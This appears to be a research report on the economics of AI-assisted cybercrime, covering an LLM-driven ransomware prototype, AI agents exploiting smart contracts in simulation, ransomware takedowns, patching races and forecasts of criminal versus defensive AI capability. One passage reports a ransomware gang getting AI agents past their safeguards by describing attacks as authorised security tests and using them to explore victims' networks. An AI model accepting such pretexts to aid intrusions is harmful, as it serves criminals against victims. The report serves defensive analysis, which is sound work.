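For *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), Raz, Udeshi and colleagues built a prototype at New York University to test whether a language model could run ransomware on an infected computer without human help. The model surveyed the computer, picked out sensitive files, wrote code to encrypt, copy or destroy them, and composed a ransom note. They tested the prototype with two open-weight models on a simulated personal computer, company server and industrial controller. A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge, and would have cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's prices.

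The researchers argue that such low costs would let criminals profit from victims too small to be worth a skilled team's time. However, the 70 cents covers only the middle of an attack, because the prototype started on a computer that the attacker had already infected and the researchers did not model negotiation or payment. The prototype also made no attempt to spread through a network or hide from security software. The smaller model implemented the encryption correctly in only one of eight cases. An attacker could work around most of the errors, but in rare cases they would make the files unrecoverable, and the attacker could not sell the victim a way to restore them.

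Access to a company cost an average of $439 in early 2026. At that price, the model's fee would be less than 0.2% of the combined cost, so it hardly changes how many victims have to pay for the attacks to break even.

Whether attacking small victims is profitable depends even more on the cost of access. Suppose a small firm would pay $2,000 and the attacker keeps all of it. If access costs $439, more than one victim in five has to pay for the attacker to break even. If an agent can get in by itself through an old flaw, as JadePuffer's did, and each attempt costs 70 cents, about one in 2,900 is enough. Clark expects agents to make it almost free to try every known flaw against neglected systems, which would make attacking small victims much more attractive.

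Collecting the money would then be the main obstacle. The attacker would have to convince thousands of small firms that an unknown criminal will send a working decryption key, and many of those firms would have to learn how to buy cryptocurrency. AI could conduct those conversations, but a new group would still have no record of sending keys to victims who paid.

The group behind the Aur0ra ransomware has kept people in charge of more of the attack. Sophos found that the group gave AI agents stolen logins and let them explore victims' networks and collect passwords (Markovic, 2026, *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*). People still broke in and launched the ransomware. The group got around the models' safeguards by describing the attacks as authorised security tests. Three of the victims whose networks the agents had taken over later appeared on the group's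 leak site.

Aur0ra has also collected money. The security company CloudSEK examined files from one affiliate that had targeted more than twenty organisations between April and July 2026. It also worked with TRM Labs to trace a ransom payment. It is not clear how much AI contributed to the attack that led to the payment.

### Theft from smart contracts

Thieves who steal from smart contracts don't need to persuade anyone to pay a ransom. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it according to fixed rules. People use smart contracts to trade and lend cryptocurrency, and the contracts hold more than $111 billion, according to *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025). If the rules contain an exploitable mistake, one transaction can send the money to the attacker, who still has to launder it.

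These programs also suit AI agents because an agent can rehearse a theft on a private copy of the blockchain and see whether it would make money. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which presents a newer agent system for the same task, distinguishes finding a flaw from proving that someone could exploit it. A rehearsal provides that proof before the attacker risks anything.

Gervais and Zhou built an agent called A1 and tested it on 36 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2021 and 2025. They ran it twice on each contract with each of six models. Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran a larger test in 2025 for Anthropic's fellows programme and the research training programme MATS. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020, and they gave each of ten models up to eight attempts per contract. Both teams worked only in simulation.

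Some of the models' training data might have included accounts of the older thefts, so Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison using only thefts that happened after the models' training cutoffs.

| Test | Contracts with a known flaw | Contracts the agents exploited | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Zhou | 36 | 26 | $9.33 million |
| Xiao and colleagues, all contracts | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
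| Xiao and colleagues, recent thefts only | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |

Takings from recent thefts had risen from about $5,000 to $4.6 million in a year, doubling roughly every 1.3 months. But two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million, so the trend depends heavily on when a model first managed to rob those two. The other 17 yielded about $370,000 altogether, and a rise from $5,000 to that amount in a year would still mean doubling about every two months.

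Gervais and Zhou's total is even more concentrated. Uranium, a contract that attackers robbed in 2021, accounts for $8.59 million of the total, or 92%, while five of the 26 successful exploits yielded almost nothing.

More capable models succeeded more often and could also take more money through the same flaw. On one of the two valuable contracts in SCONE-bench, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 looked for every pool of money that the flaw exposed. Both studies used models from 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so an agent today should find more flaws and take more from each. Yet the benchmark can't show whether a search would be profitable, because every contract in it was known to have a flaw, while a real attacker also has to pay to search many contracts that have none.

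### The expected profit from a search

Xiao and colleagues measured that cost by running agents on contracts with no known flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts that appeared on the blockchain Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025. They kept only tokens with public source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available on exchanges, which left 2,849. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476.

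The expected profit per contract follows from these figures. The chance of finding an exploitable flaw was 2 in 2,849, or 0.07%, and the average flaw was worth $1,847:

Expected takings = (2 / 2,849) × $1,847 ≈ $1.30

Expected profit = $1.30 − $1.22 ≈ $0.08

That comes to $218 over the whole search, a return of about 6%. If an attacker could repeat the search on equally good contracts and reinvest everything, ten rounds would turn $3,476 into about $6,400. The loop would work, but additional costs above 6% of takings would stop it. Laundering alone might cost that much, since the cheapest case in the earlier estimates was 9%. An attacker who could pay for AI in cryptocurrency might avoid most of the laundering cost.

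Profit also depends heavily on luck. If searches of this size find two flaws on average, about 40% of them will find one or none. An attacker would probably lose money in those cases, because neither of the two flaws found here was worth enough to cover the cost by itself.

Falling AI costs would make automated attacks more profitable. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens Claude models needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations. If the cost of the whole search fell by the same proportion, the profit would rise from $218 to about $2,650. The saving could be smaller, because most of the money went on runs that found nothing. Better filters could reduce that waste, and a stronger model might find flaws that GPT-5 missed.

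Gervais and Zhou estimate that an attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth about $6,000, assuming that one contract in a thousand has a flaw of the kind they tested. Their published costs give a similar figure. A thousand runs with the most expensive model, at $3.59 each, cost $3,590 and reach one flawed contract, which the agent exploits about 63% of the time, so each successful exploit costs about $5,700. The two flaws in Xiao and colleagues' search were worth much less than this, but GPT-5 cost only about a third as much per run. Cheaper models cost as little as a cent per run in Gervais and Zhou's tests, but they exploited far fewer contracts.

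Defenders need a flaw to be worth $60,000, ten times as much as attackers do. This gap would be expected if defenders' reward were 10% of the money they protected, while a thief could take all of it. Gervais and Zhou ask whether AI agents therefore inevitably favour attack. The disadvantage applies mainly to outsiders who search other people's contracts for rewards. A developer who stands to lose the whole amount gains as much from finding the flaw as a thief would, and could check a single contract before launch for a few dollars. Many developers will not run this check, especially if the money at risk belongs to their users.

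### Competition for the remaining flaws

An attacker cannot keep profiting from the same contracts, because robbing a contract empties it. Others are also searching for flaws. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money exposed by one of the two flaws their agent had found, an anonymous researcher recovered it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the other, an attacker used it to take about $1,000.

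Even one competitor could have made the search unprofitable. If two attackers had each spent $3,476 on the same contracts, they would have been competing for $3,694 and would have lost about $1,600 each on average. If the cost fell by 70%, three attackers could make a small profit on average, but four would lose money. Cheaper AI may therefore bring in more attackers without making any of them much richer.

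New contracts give attackers more targets, but at a limited rate. The 2,849 contracts appeared over six months, or about 475 a month. Searching each one once would have cost about $580 a month and brought in about $615. An attacker with a million dollars could not have earned much more from these contracts than one with a thousand. The true number of targets is probably higher, since some contracts may have lost their money before October, and other blockchains would add more. Still, even if the attacker reinvested all profits, growth would depend on how many flawed contracts other people create.

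Speed could be worth more than extra searching. The larger of the two flaws was worth $2,500 in October 2025, but it could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held the most money. Gervais and Zhou estimate from past attacks that a defender who detects a flaw immediately has an 86% to 89% chance of acting before a thief does, but only a 6% to 21% chance after a week's delay. A group that reinvested in faster monitoring might therefore gain an advantage until its rivals did the same.

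Defenders can permanently reduce the number of vulnerable contracts by testing them before launch, and Xiao and colleagues released their benchmark partly to help with this. Contracts already on a blockchain are harder to protect because many cannot be changed and their developers may be hard to reach. The researchers tried to contact the developers of two flawed contracts, but one did not reply and they found no way to reach the other.

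### Real thefts

TRM Labs counted 201 cryptocurrency hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier. Cheap AI agents could explain the rise if they made many small thefts worthwhile, but so could more people attacking by hand or TRM getting better at detecting small thefts.

Eight of the hacks, or about 4%, caused 75% of the losses. On average, each of these took about 72 times as much as each of the smaller hacks. Even if all 118 additional hacks were automated thefts of that smaller kind, they would account for only about 15% of the losses.

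Xiao and colleagues write that AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 without human help. That share is based on the number of exploits on their list, which excludes thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people. The largest thefts often rely on those methods, as the one from Binance did.

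## How takedowns and better defence reduce criminal capability

In the worked example, a group loses 30% of its capability in every period, but real losses are less even. A group may lose little more than the occasional tool for years, then lose its servers, name and most of its partners within weeks. The loss rate, *d*, also depends on what the group owns, because some assets are much easier to destroy than others.

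### What a group can lose

Servers are easy to seize but easy to replace. In May 2025, police in Operation Endgame, which Europol coordinates, took down about 300 servers and 650 internet domains behind malware that criminals use to get into networks. One target was Qakbot, a loader that police had already disrupted in 2023. Black Basta had relied on it until then. Arrests do more lasting damage because they remove skilled people. Police arrested four Russians in an operation against the Phobos and 8Base ransomware, and both brands declined in 2025.

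Publishing a criminal's identity may sometimes be enough to take a group offline. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) identifies the operator of a group called Devman as Tramp, the former Conti manager who seems to have led Black Basta. Interpol listed Tramp as wanted in January 2026, and all of Devman's leak sites were offline by early February. However, Tramp's skills survived the end of two earlier brands and may survive this one too.

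An exploit for a secret flaw loses value as potential victims install the patch, and is worth almost nothing once they all have. Criminal groups also weaken their own products through mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine mentions VolkLocker, a ransomware strain with encryption so faulty that some victims can recover their files for free.

| Asset | Usual result of a takedown |
|---|---|
| Servers and domains | Lost, but replaceable within days |
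| Skills and contacts | Survive unless police arrest the people |
| Stolen data | Survives wherever the group kept another copy |
| Software | Survives, though defenders and rivals may now have it too |
| Anonymity | Lost for good once police publish a name |
| Reputation | Badly damaged, and hard to buy back |

### LockBit before and after February 2024

LockBit accounted for 25% of the victims on ransomware leak sites in 2023, about twice the share of its nearest rival, according to Computer Weekly's *The LockBit takedown one year on*. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and their partners took over its leak site and management panel in Operation Cronos. Security Affairs' *More details about Operation Cronos that disrupted Lockbit operation* reports that they also took down 28 affiliate servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested two people.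 In May they named LockBit's Russian leader and imposed sanctions on him.

LockBit also lost an investment. *Unveiling the Fallout*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes an unreleased version of the group's ransomware, written from scratch. Trend Micro analysed this version and publicised it through the seized leak site, so defenders could prepare for it before LockBit had earned anything from it.

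The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports the early results for affiliates and attacks in Britain. The revenue figure comes from Chainalysis, as cited by Castaño and colleagues.

| Measure | Before the operation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | 194 | 69 in May 2024 |
| Monthly attacks in the UK | 100 (index) | 27 by May 2024 |
| Ransom revenue | 100 (index) | Just over 20 in 2024 |
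| Share of all leak-site victims | 25% in 2023 | 8% in early 2026 |

The fall in the number of LockBit affiliates is weaker evidence of the takedown's effect than the fall in attacks. Up to 114 of the 194 affiliates had never received a ransom, and Trend Micro reports that LockBit's leader expelled affiliates who had brought in no money. Those expulsions alone could have cut the number to about 80. The NCA also judged that less sophisticated affiliates were carrying out the remaining attacks.

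LockBit had a new leak site within five days of the police operation, but its business did not recover. Trend Micro examined the 95 victims that the group posted over the following weeks. More than two thirds came from attacks before the operation, and Trend Micro could not date another 21, so it could confirm at most about ten as new. In one negotiation LockBit asked for only $2,800. An access broker advertising on a forum refused to deal with anyone from the group. Some of this distrust predated the operation, since two leading criminal forums had already banned LockBit's leader.

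By April 2025 LockBit's panel had 75 user accounts, but only five were labelled "verified". Castaño and colleagues matched at least seven usernames to affiliates from before the operation, under 4% of the original 194. LockBit released new software in September 2025 and climbed to fourth place in the first quarter of 2026, with 163 victims. More than half of those appeared in January, which Check Point Research thinks reflects access saved up before the launch. The recovery did not last, and RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, a page that tracks the group's leak site, showed 18 posts in the 30 days to 22 August 2026, or about 2% of the trade's total at the first quarter's pace.

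LockBit also changed where it looks for victims. More than half used to be American, but that share had fallen to 21% in early 2026, while the shares from Italy, Brazil and Turkey rose. Check Point Research suspects that the group is avoiding countries whose police pursue it. If so, enforcement has raised *d* and also lowered *r*, because the group is giving up many of the richest companies.

A loss of this size can outweigh years of reinvestment. Suppose the group in the worked example loses 75% of its $10 million of capability in one period instead of 30%. Even if it reinvests all $6.4 million of its retained profit, it ends the period with $8.9 million. If it reinvests half, it ends with $5.7 million and needs nearly 30 periods to recover at its normal growth of 2%. LockBit probably did worse, because its profit fell along with its capability.

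### Where ALPHV's affiliates went

Disrupting one group often benefits its rivals. ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, accounted for 12% of the victims listed on leak sites in 2023. After the FBI disrupted the group that December, LockBit openly invited ALPHV's affiliates to switch. Trend Micro found that 20 affiliates registered with LockBit that month, compared with fewer than ten a month over the previous year and a half. ALPHV closed in March 2024, after collecting about $22 million from the American health-payments company Change Healthcare. The affiliate responsible for the attack said ALPHV had kept the affiliate's share.

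RansomHub, which had appeared only weeks earlier, instead let affiliates collect the ransom themselves and pass on 10% afterwards. Black Kite's *Threat Actors Surge* ranks RansomHub first in the year to March 2025, with 736 victims. It vanished that spring and had no victims in Black Kite's next reporting year. Qilin grew as RansomHub disappeared, but Black Kite warns that the data do not show that Qilin directly replaced it. According to Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025*, Akira and Play probably owe some of their success to affiliates from defunct groups such as LockBit.

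The takedowns therefore reduced the capability of particular groups much more than that of the whole trade. Total attacks would have dropped by about 30% if LockBit's had fallen everywhere as they did in Britain, ALPHV's had stopped and nobody had replaced them. FinCEN's count of incidents fell by only 2% in 2024. But payments fell by 33%, so the affiliates who moved seem to have kept attacking but earned less. Victims' growing refusal to pay explains part of the difference. New groups also lacked the reputations that had persuaded large companies to negotiate.

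### More groups, with less money each

TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* counts 161 active ransomware strains in 2025. Of these, 93 were new, almost twice as many as in 2024. A strain is a version of the software, and one group can use several, so counts of groups are lower. Check Point Research found 85 groups in the third quarter of 2025, 71 in early 2026 and, in *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026*, a record 93.

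The market share of the largest groups has swung so much that a single quarter is poor evidence of a trend. The top ten had 56% of victims in the third quarter of 2025, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025). Their share rose to 71% two quarters later, which the company took as a decisive return to consolidation. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen below half, a record low (Davison, 2026, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*).

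Starting a ransomware group costs little, which explains much of the growth in the number of groups. The Gentlemen had no victims in August 2025 but was the busiest group a year later. Its founder had left Qilin over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. Palmer (2026), in *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*, reports that the founder then attracted former colleagues by offering affiliates 90% of each ransom. According to the security company Nord Security, The Gentlemen carried out 383 attacks in the third quarter of 2026 and Qilin carried out 363. Lagonsin (2026), in *Ransomware victim numbers flat as active groups hit record*, reports that leaked chats suggest a small team built The Gentlemen's operation.

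The Gentlemen's lead in attacks did not necessarily make its founders rich. If both groups earned the same average amount per attack, The Gentlemen's core team, which keeps 10%, would have received only 53% to 70% as much as Qilin's, which keeps 15% to 20%. The true figure is probably lower, because only 13% of The Gentlemen's victims in early 2026 were American.

Most new groups are much weaker than The Gentlemen. The median lifespan of groups that Black Kite first saw in the middle six months of 2025 was 4.9 months, compared with 12.8 months for groups that appeared in the same part of 2024. Black Basta needed a year to replace its loader and had spent two years on Breaker. A group that expects to last five months has little reason to begin such projects and could not easily pay for them. If a new group collected $100,000 in ransoms and kept a fifth, its $20,000 would pay for Conti's six-person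 research team for less than two months.

Fragmentation also gives groups less reason to treat paying victims well. Check Point Research argues that large brands invest in working decryption tools because future victims must believe that paying will recover their files, whereas a brand with no future does not need that trust. The argument has limits, since the NCA found many cases in which LockBit's decryption tools failed, even though it was the largest brand.

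The richest groups can still invest. TRM estimates that Akira received about $150 million in 2025, roughly 18% of all ransom payments. If its core group kept a fifth, it had $30 million, about 17 times the annual payroll in the Conti manager's budget. Fragmentation weakens reinvestment loops in most groups but does little to stop attacks, because affiliates can join a new group within weeks.

TRM recommends targeting the suppliers that many groups share. Access brokers are easier to identify than the groups they serve because they have to advertise. TRM also traced money from four ransomware operations through a single set of almost 200 addresses. TRM sells tracing tools to the police, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the economic argument is sound. Removing a shared supplier raises *d* for all its customers at once, and they cannot avoid the loss by changing their names.

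### The race between exploits and patches

Attackers usually exploit a new flaw before most organisations fix it. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), a study by Google's security company Mandiant, put the average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation at five days for flaws exploited in 2023, down from 32 days in 2021 and 2022. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws it tracked in firewalls and similar devices within the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so. If 1,000 organisations had the same flaw and patched at those rates, about 730 would still be exposed after a month and 460 at the end of the year.

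The comparison makes defenders' position look worse than it is, because the five-day figure is for the fastest attacker anywhere and the 32-day figure is for a typical defender. Most exposed organisations are not targeted by the fastest attacker in the first week. But many devices stay unpatched for much longer, so groups such as Black Basta can manage with published exploits.

Patching also comes too late for a company whose network the attackers have already entered. According to Check Point Research, The Gentlemen held about 14,700 compromised FortiGate firewalls, most of them broken into through a flaw that the manufacturer disclosed in January 2025. The group was still using them a year later. At 383 attacks a quarter and one device per victim, it would take almost ten years to use them all. Owners will clean or replace many of the devices long before then, but this would have little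 effect on the group's attacks.

Even perfect patching would leave attackers other ways in. Attackers first got in through critical flaws in 44% of the attacks that Black Kite studied, as Palmer (2026) reports in *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report*. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* found that 79% of attacks began with an attack on someone's identity, such as with a stolen password. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the companies must be classifying attacks differently, but by either figure, patching would not have prevented a large share of attacks.

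### The defenders' own loop

Defenders have far more money than criminals. The research company Gartner forecast in 2025 that organisations would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026, nearly 300 times what ransomware groups collected in 2025. But defenders have to spread this money across every network that somebody might attack, and a company does not earn more by being safer, so its security budget has to come out of its ordinary business. Security companies come closest to a reinvestment loop, because they can spend part of their revenue on a better product and sell it to thousands of customers, much as the makers of scam software do.

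Insurance can give companies a direct financial reason to improve their security. Insurers cover losses from attacks, so they benefit when customers keep good backups and protect their logins, and they can make both a condition of cover. But insurers could also help criminals by paying ransoms. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (2023), a RUSI study, found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay than others. It also found that insurers had done less to improve security than many people had hoped.

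AI now lets defenders find software flaws much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing*, which gave large technology companies and the maintainers of important open-source software early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits and reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Early access gives defenders a head start that criminals cannot buy with their profits. But more than 99% of those flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the project. The head start helps only if developers write the fixes, and customers install them, before criminals obtain a model that can find the same flaws.

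Other work aims to rule out whole classes of error in advance. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Such a proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test checks only the inputs somebody tried. Writing these proofs used to be too slow for most software; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

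In some of the 123 libraries, Claude had to patch bugs before it could complete the proof. Each of those fixes could make an exploit worthless, and a proof may also stop criminals from finding a replacement of the same kind. However, a proof covers only the properties someone chose to state. One result, for example, rules out memory errors in certain test programs for inputs up to a set size, but it would not stop an intruder with an employee's password.

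### Small firms and hospitals

These improvements reach the best-equipped organisations first. A large bank can search its own code for flaws with a new model, replace old equipment and employ people to watch its network at night. A small firm may have one outside technician who visits when something breaks. It benefits when a cloud provider updates software automatically, but nobody updates the forgotten firewall in its office.

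Hospitals have money for security but less freedom to use it. Staff cannot easily switch off a system that patients depend on, and a scanner may run old software that only its manufacturer can change. Hospitals are also under great pressure to restore service quickly after an attack. LockBit's affiliates targeted more than 100 hospitals and healthcare companies, according to the NCA. After one affiliate attacked a children's hospital in 2022, LockBit apologised and said it had expelled the attacker, but the affiliate stayed and built another 127 attacks. Coker reports that claimed attacks on healthcare and education rose significantly in the third quarter of 2026.

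Better defence at large companies can make small ones more attractive by comparison. Suppose an attempt on a large firm has a 2% chance of earning $200,000, and an attempt on a small firm has a 10% chance of earning $20,000. The attacker's expected earnings per attempt are $4,000 from the large firm and $2,000 from the small one. If the large firm cuts the attacker's chance to 0.5%, expected earnings there fall to $1,000, and the small firm becomes the better target although its own defences haven't changed. The attacker earns less than before, which lowers *r*, but the small firm is now more likely to be attacked.

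Recent ransomware payments fit this pattern. TRM found that the number of strains receiving payments of $1,000 to $10,000 rose from six to 15 in 2025, while activity declined in the $250,000 to $500,000 range. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Ransomware attacks hit SMBs harder than ever* that small and medium-sized businesses were suffering more than before by July 2026. New groups with little skill would also choose small victims, so better defence at large companies may be only part of the reason for this shift.

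## Forecasting the gap between criminal and defensive capability

A small firm's risk depends partly on whether criminals improve faster than its defences. The accounting model can give a rough forecast for a criminal group, based on the evidence on ransomware, fraud and laundering. Comparing the group with its victims also requires an estimate of how long each side takes to adopt new AI.

### A range for each term

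The ranges below describe a ransomware group with $10 million of capability, and each period is one year.

| Term | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gained per dollar spent, *e* | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Unknown |
| Reinvestment rate, *s* | 14% | 40% | 61% | Inferred from Conti's accounts |
| Share lost to laundering and seizure, *f* | 10% | 20% | 30% | Freezes measured, brokers' discounts assumed |
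| Yearly profit per dollar of capability, *r* | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Unknown |
| Loss rate, *d* | 15% | 30% | 50% | Inferred from takedowns and group lifespans |
| Outside capability gained in a year, *X* | None | $1 million | $3 million | Unknown |

A loss rate of 50% is roughly what would result if half of all groups disappeared within a year, as nearly half of those that Black Kite first saw in mid-2024 did. A takedown like LockBit's can remove 75% of a group's capability, but a group does not suffer one every year. If a group has a one-in-five chance of such a takedown each year and loses 15% in other years, its average annual loss is 27%, which is close to the middle value.

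Nobody has measured *e*, *r* or *X* for any criminal group. The ranges for them are guesses, mostly around the values in the original example. They are wide enough to show how much the forecast depends on these three values.

### Growth from profit, from outside AI and from both

The table compares three cases, with every other term at its middle value. In one, the group grows from profit alone and gets no outside capability. In another, it grows only from outside capability because its members take all the profit.

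| Case | Change in first year | Capability after five years if *X* stays the same | Capability after five years if *X* grows by half each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | −4.4% | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Outside capability alone | −20% | $4.5 million | $11.0 million |
| Both | +5.6% | $12.6 million | $20.5 million |

The group that relies on profit loses capability slowly, because each year it adds 25.6% and loses 30%. The group that relies on AI loses capability much faster at first. But if the value of the help it gets from AI grows by 50% a year, it overtakes the profit-only group in the fourth year without reinvesting anything. The 50% rate is invented, and nobody knows how quickly the value of AI to criminals is rising.

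The estimates based on the middle values are also very uncertain. In the profit-only case, capability would fall by 48% a year if every term were at the end of its range that is worst for the group, and rise by 117% a year if every term were at the best end. Neither extreme is likely, but there is too little evidence to say whether a typical group's capability would grow or shrink without outside help.

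The next table changes one term at a time to show which gaps in the evidence matter most. It starts from the case with both sources of growth, in which capability rises by 5.6% in the first year.

| Term changed | Growth at the end worst for the group | Growth at the end best for the group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per dollar of capability, *r* | −7.2% | +31.2% | 38 points |
| Loss rate, *d* | −14.4% | +20.6% | 35 points |
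| Reinvestment rate, *s* | −11.0% | +19.0% | 30 points |
| Outside capability, *X* | −4.4% | +25.6% | 30 points |
| Capability per dollar spent, *e* | −7.2% | +18.4% | 26 points |
| Laundering and seizure, *f* | +2.4% | +8.8% | 6 points |

Profit per dollar of capability ranks first partly because its guessed range is so wide. If each term instead changed by a tenth of its middle value, the loss rate would have the largest effect, moving growth by 3 points, compared with about 2.6 for profit per dollar. Laundering costs have the smallest effect in both tests, although they are the best documented of the six terms. Better tracing data would therefore improve a forecast less than a reliable estimate of what a group earns from its existing capability.

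### The adoption-lag formula

Money matters less for outside capability than timing does, because most groups can afford the models once they are available. Suppose the capability of the best models doubles every *T* months. Criminals trail the best models by *Lc* months and defenders trail them by *Ld* months, so each side can do what the best models could do that many months ago. Then

Criminal capability relative to defensive capability = 2^((Ld − Lc) / T)

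This formula, like the accounting model, is this report's own illustration. With *T* = 6, if criminals trail by 6 months and defenders by 12, the result is 2^(6/6) = 2, so the criminals are twice as capable. If criminals trail by 9 months and defenders by 3, the result is 2^(−6/6) = 1/2, so the criminals are half as capable.

The ratio of criminal to defensive capability depends on the difference between the two sides' lags in adopting AI. If both lags stay the same, the ratio doesn't change however good the models become. Faster progress by itself therefore favours neither side, but it magnifies the advantage of whichever side adopts sooner. A six-month head start makes that side 1.7 times as capable as the other if capability doubles every eight months, and 2.4 times as capable if it doubles every 4.7 months.

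A criminal who is twice as capable won't necessarily do twice as much harm. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists differences between attack and defence that a single ratio of their capabilities leaves out. Defenders design their own networks and can monitor them and recover from damage, while attackers choose the target and the time and may need only one success. Harm also depends on how victims respond, as the low payment rate after MOVEit showed.

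The two lags may also affect each other. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents an economic model in which a defender and an attacker each decide how much AI to deploy. The attacker's AI strengthens attacks and erodes the defender's protection. As the defender deploys more AI, there is more protection to erode, so each further unit of AI is worth more to the attacker. Defenders who shorten their own lag could therefore give criminals a reason to shorten theirs. Defence can still be worthwhile, because an attacker can gain more from extra AI and still be worse off than before the defender invested.

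### How quickly the best models improve at cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has published the most useful estimates of *T*. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, measures a model's capability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks it can complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with 80% reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

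Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested models with ten professional security experts, reached a similar result. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the firm's estimate of the doubling time as 5.7 months when measured from 2024 and 9.8 months when measured from 2019. A range of four to eight months for *T* covers all the recent estimates, though the newest models may be improving faster.

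AISI's tests are no longer hard enough to fully measure the best models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task because, without a limit, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate the length of task they could complete. It has since reported that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

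The ability to complete longer tasks is also only part of what a criminal needs. In AISI's larger simulations, models start with access and attack small company networks that have no active defenders. More recently, Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at long attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in shorter tests of evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. If the evasion tests reflect how well a model can hide from a real security team, attacks on defended networks may be improving more slowly than *T* suggests.

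### How far criminals and defenders trail

One estimate of the criminals' lag is how far open-weight models trail leading closed models, because criminals can use open-weight models freely as soon as they are released. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap at six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two groups use different tests, so it is unclear whether the gap has stopped narrowing.

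Expressing the gap in months can make open-weight models seem closer to the best models than they are on the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, used a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that outperformed GLM-5.2, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test, the models had to write exploits for 41 known browser flaws. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

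Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, and a criminal may be able to keep trying. A full attempt with GLM-5.2 cost AISI an estimated $46, so ten would cost $460, about the same as buying access to a company. The simulation had no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network nine failures could alert the defenders.

Some criminals use commercial models rather than wait for open-weight ones. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June 2026 security newsletter from Risky Business, mentions a single hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 had come out the previous November, so the hacker was using it within about seven months of its release, and probably sooner, since the attacks happened before they were reported.

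Others will take much longer to start using a model once they can get it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* draws on an account of criminal innovation by Anderson and colleagues, in which easier entry is only one stage. A new method also needs a way to grow, and it has to get past bottlenecks, such as cashing out, before competition limits its profits. A free model that writes good code removes few of those obstacles. *Lc* could therefore reasonably range from almost nothing, for a hacker with a working commercial account, to well over a year, for a group that sees no need to change.

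No comparable measurement exists for defenders. The companies in Project Glasswing got a leading model with almost no lag. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on "trailing-edge" organisations, which have little money or staff for security. Their lag could be years.

The same criminals can therefore be behind one victim and far ahead of another. Suppose they trail the best models by seven months and capability doubles every 4.7 months. They are then about half as capable as a bank that trails by two months, but five times as capable as a small firm that trails by 18 months. A single national figure for the gap would hide this difference.

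AISI describes the open-weight lag as preparation time for defenders who already have the best models. If a defender trails the best models by three months, the middle estimates for 2025 (*Lc* = 8, *T* = 8) give it five months to prepare and make criminals 0.65 times as capable as the defender. The middle estimates for 2026 (*Lc* = 5.5, *T* = 4.7) halve the preparation time to two and a half months, but the ratio rises only to 0.69 because faster progress makes each month of the defender's lead count for more.

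### What nine security experts expected

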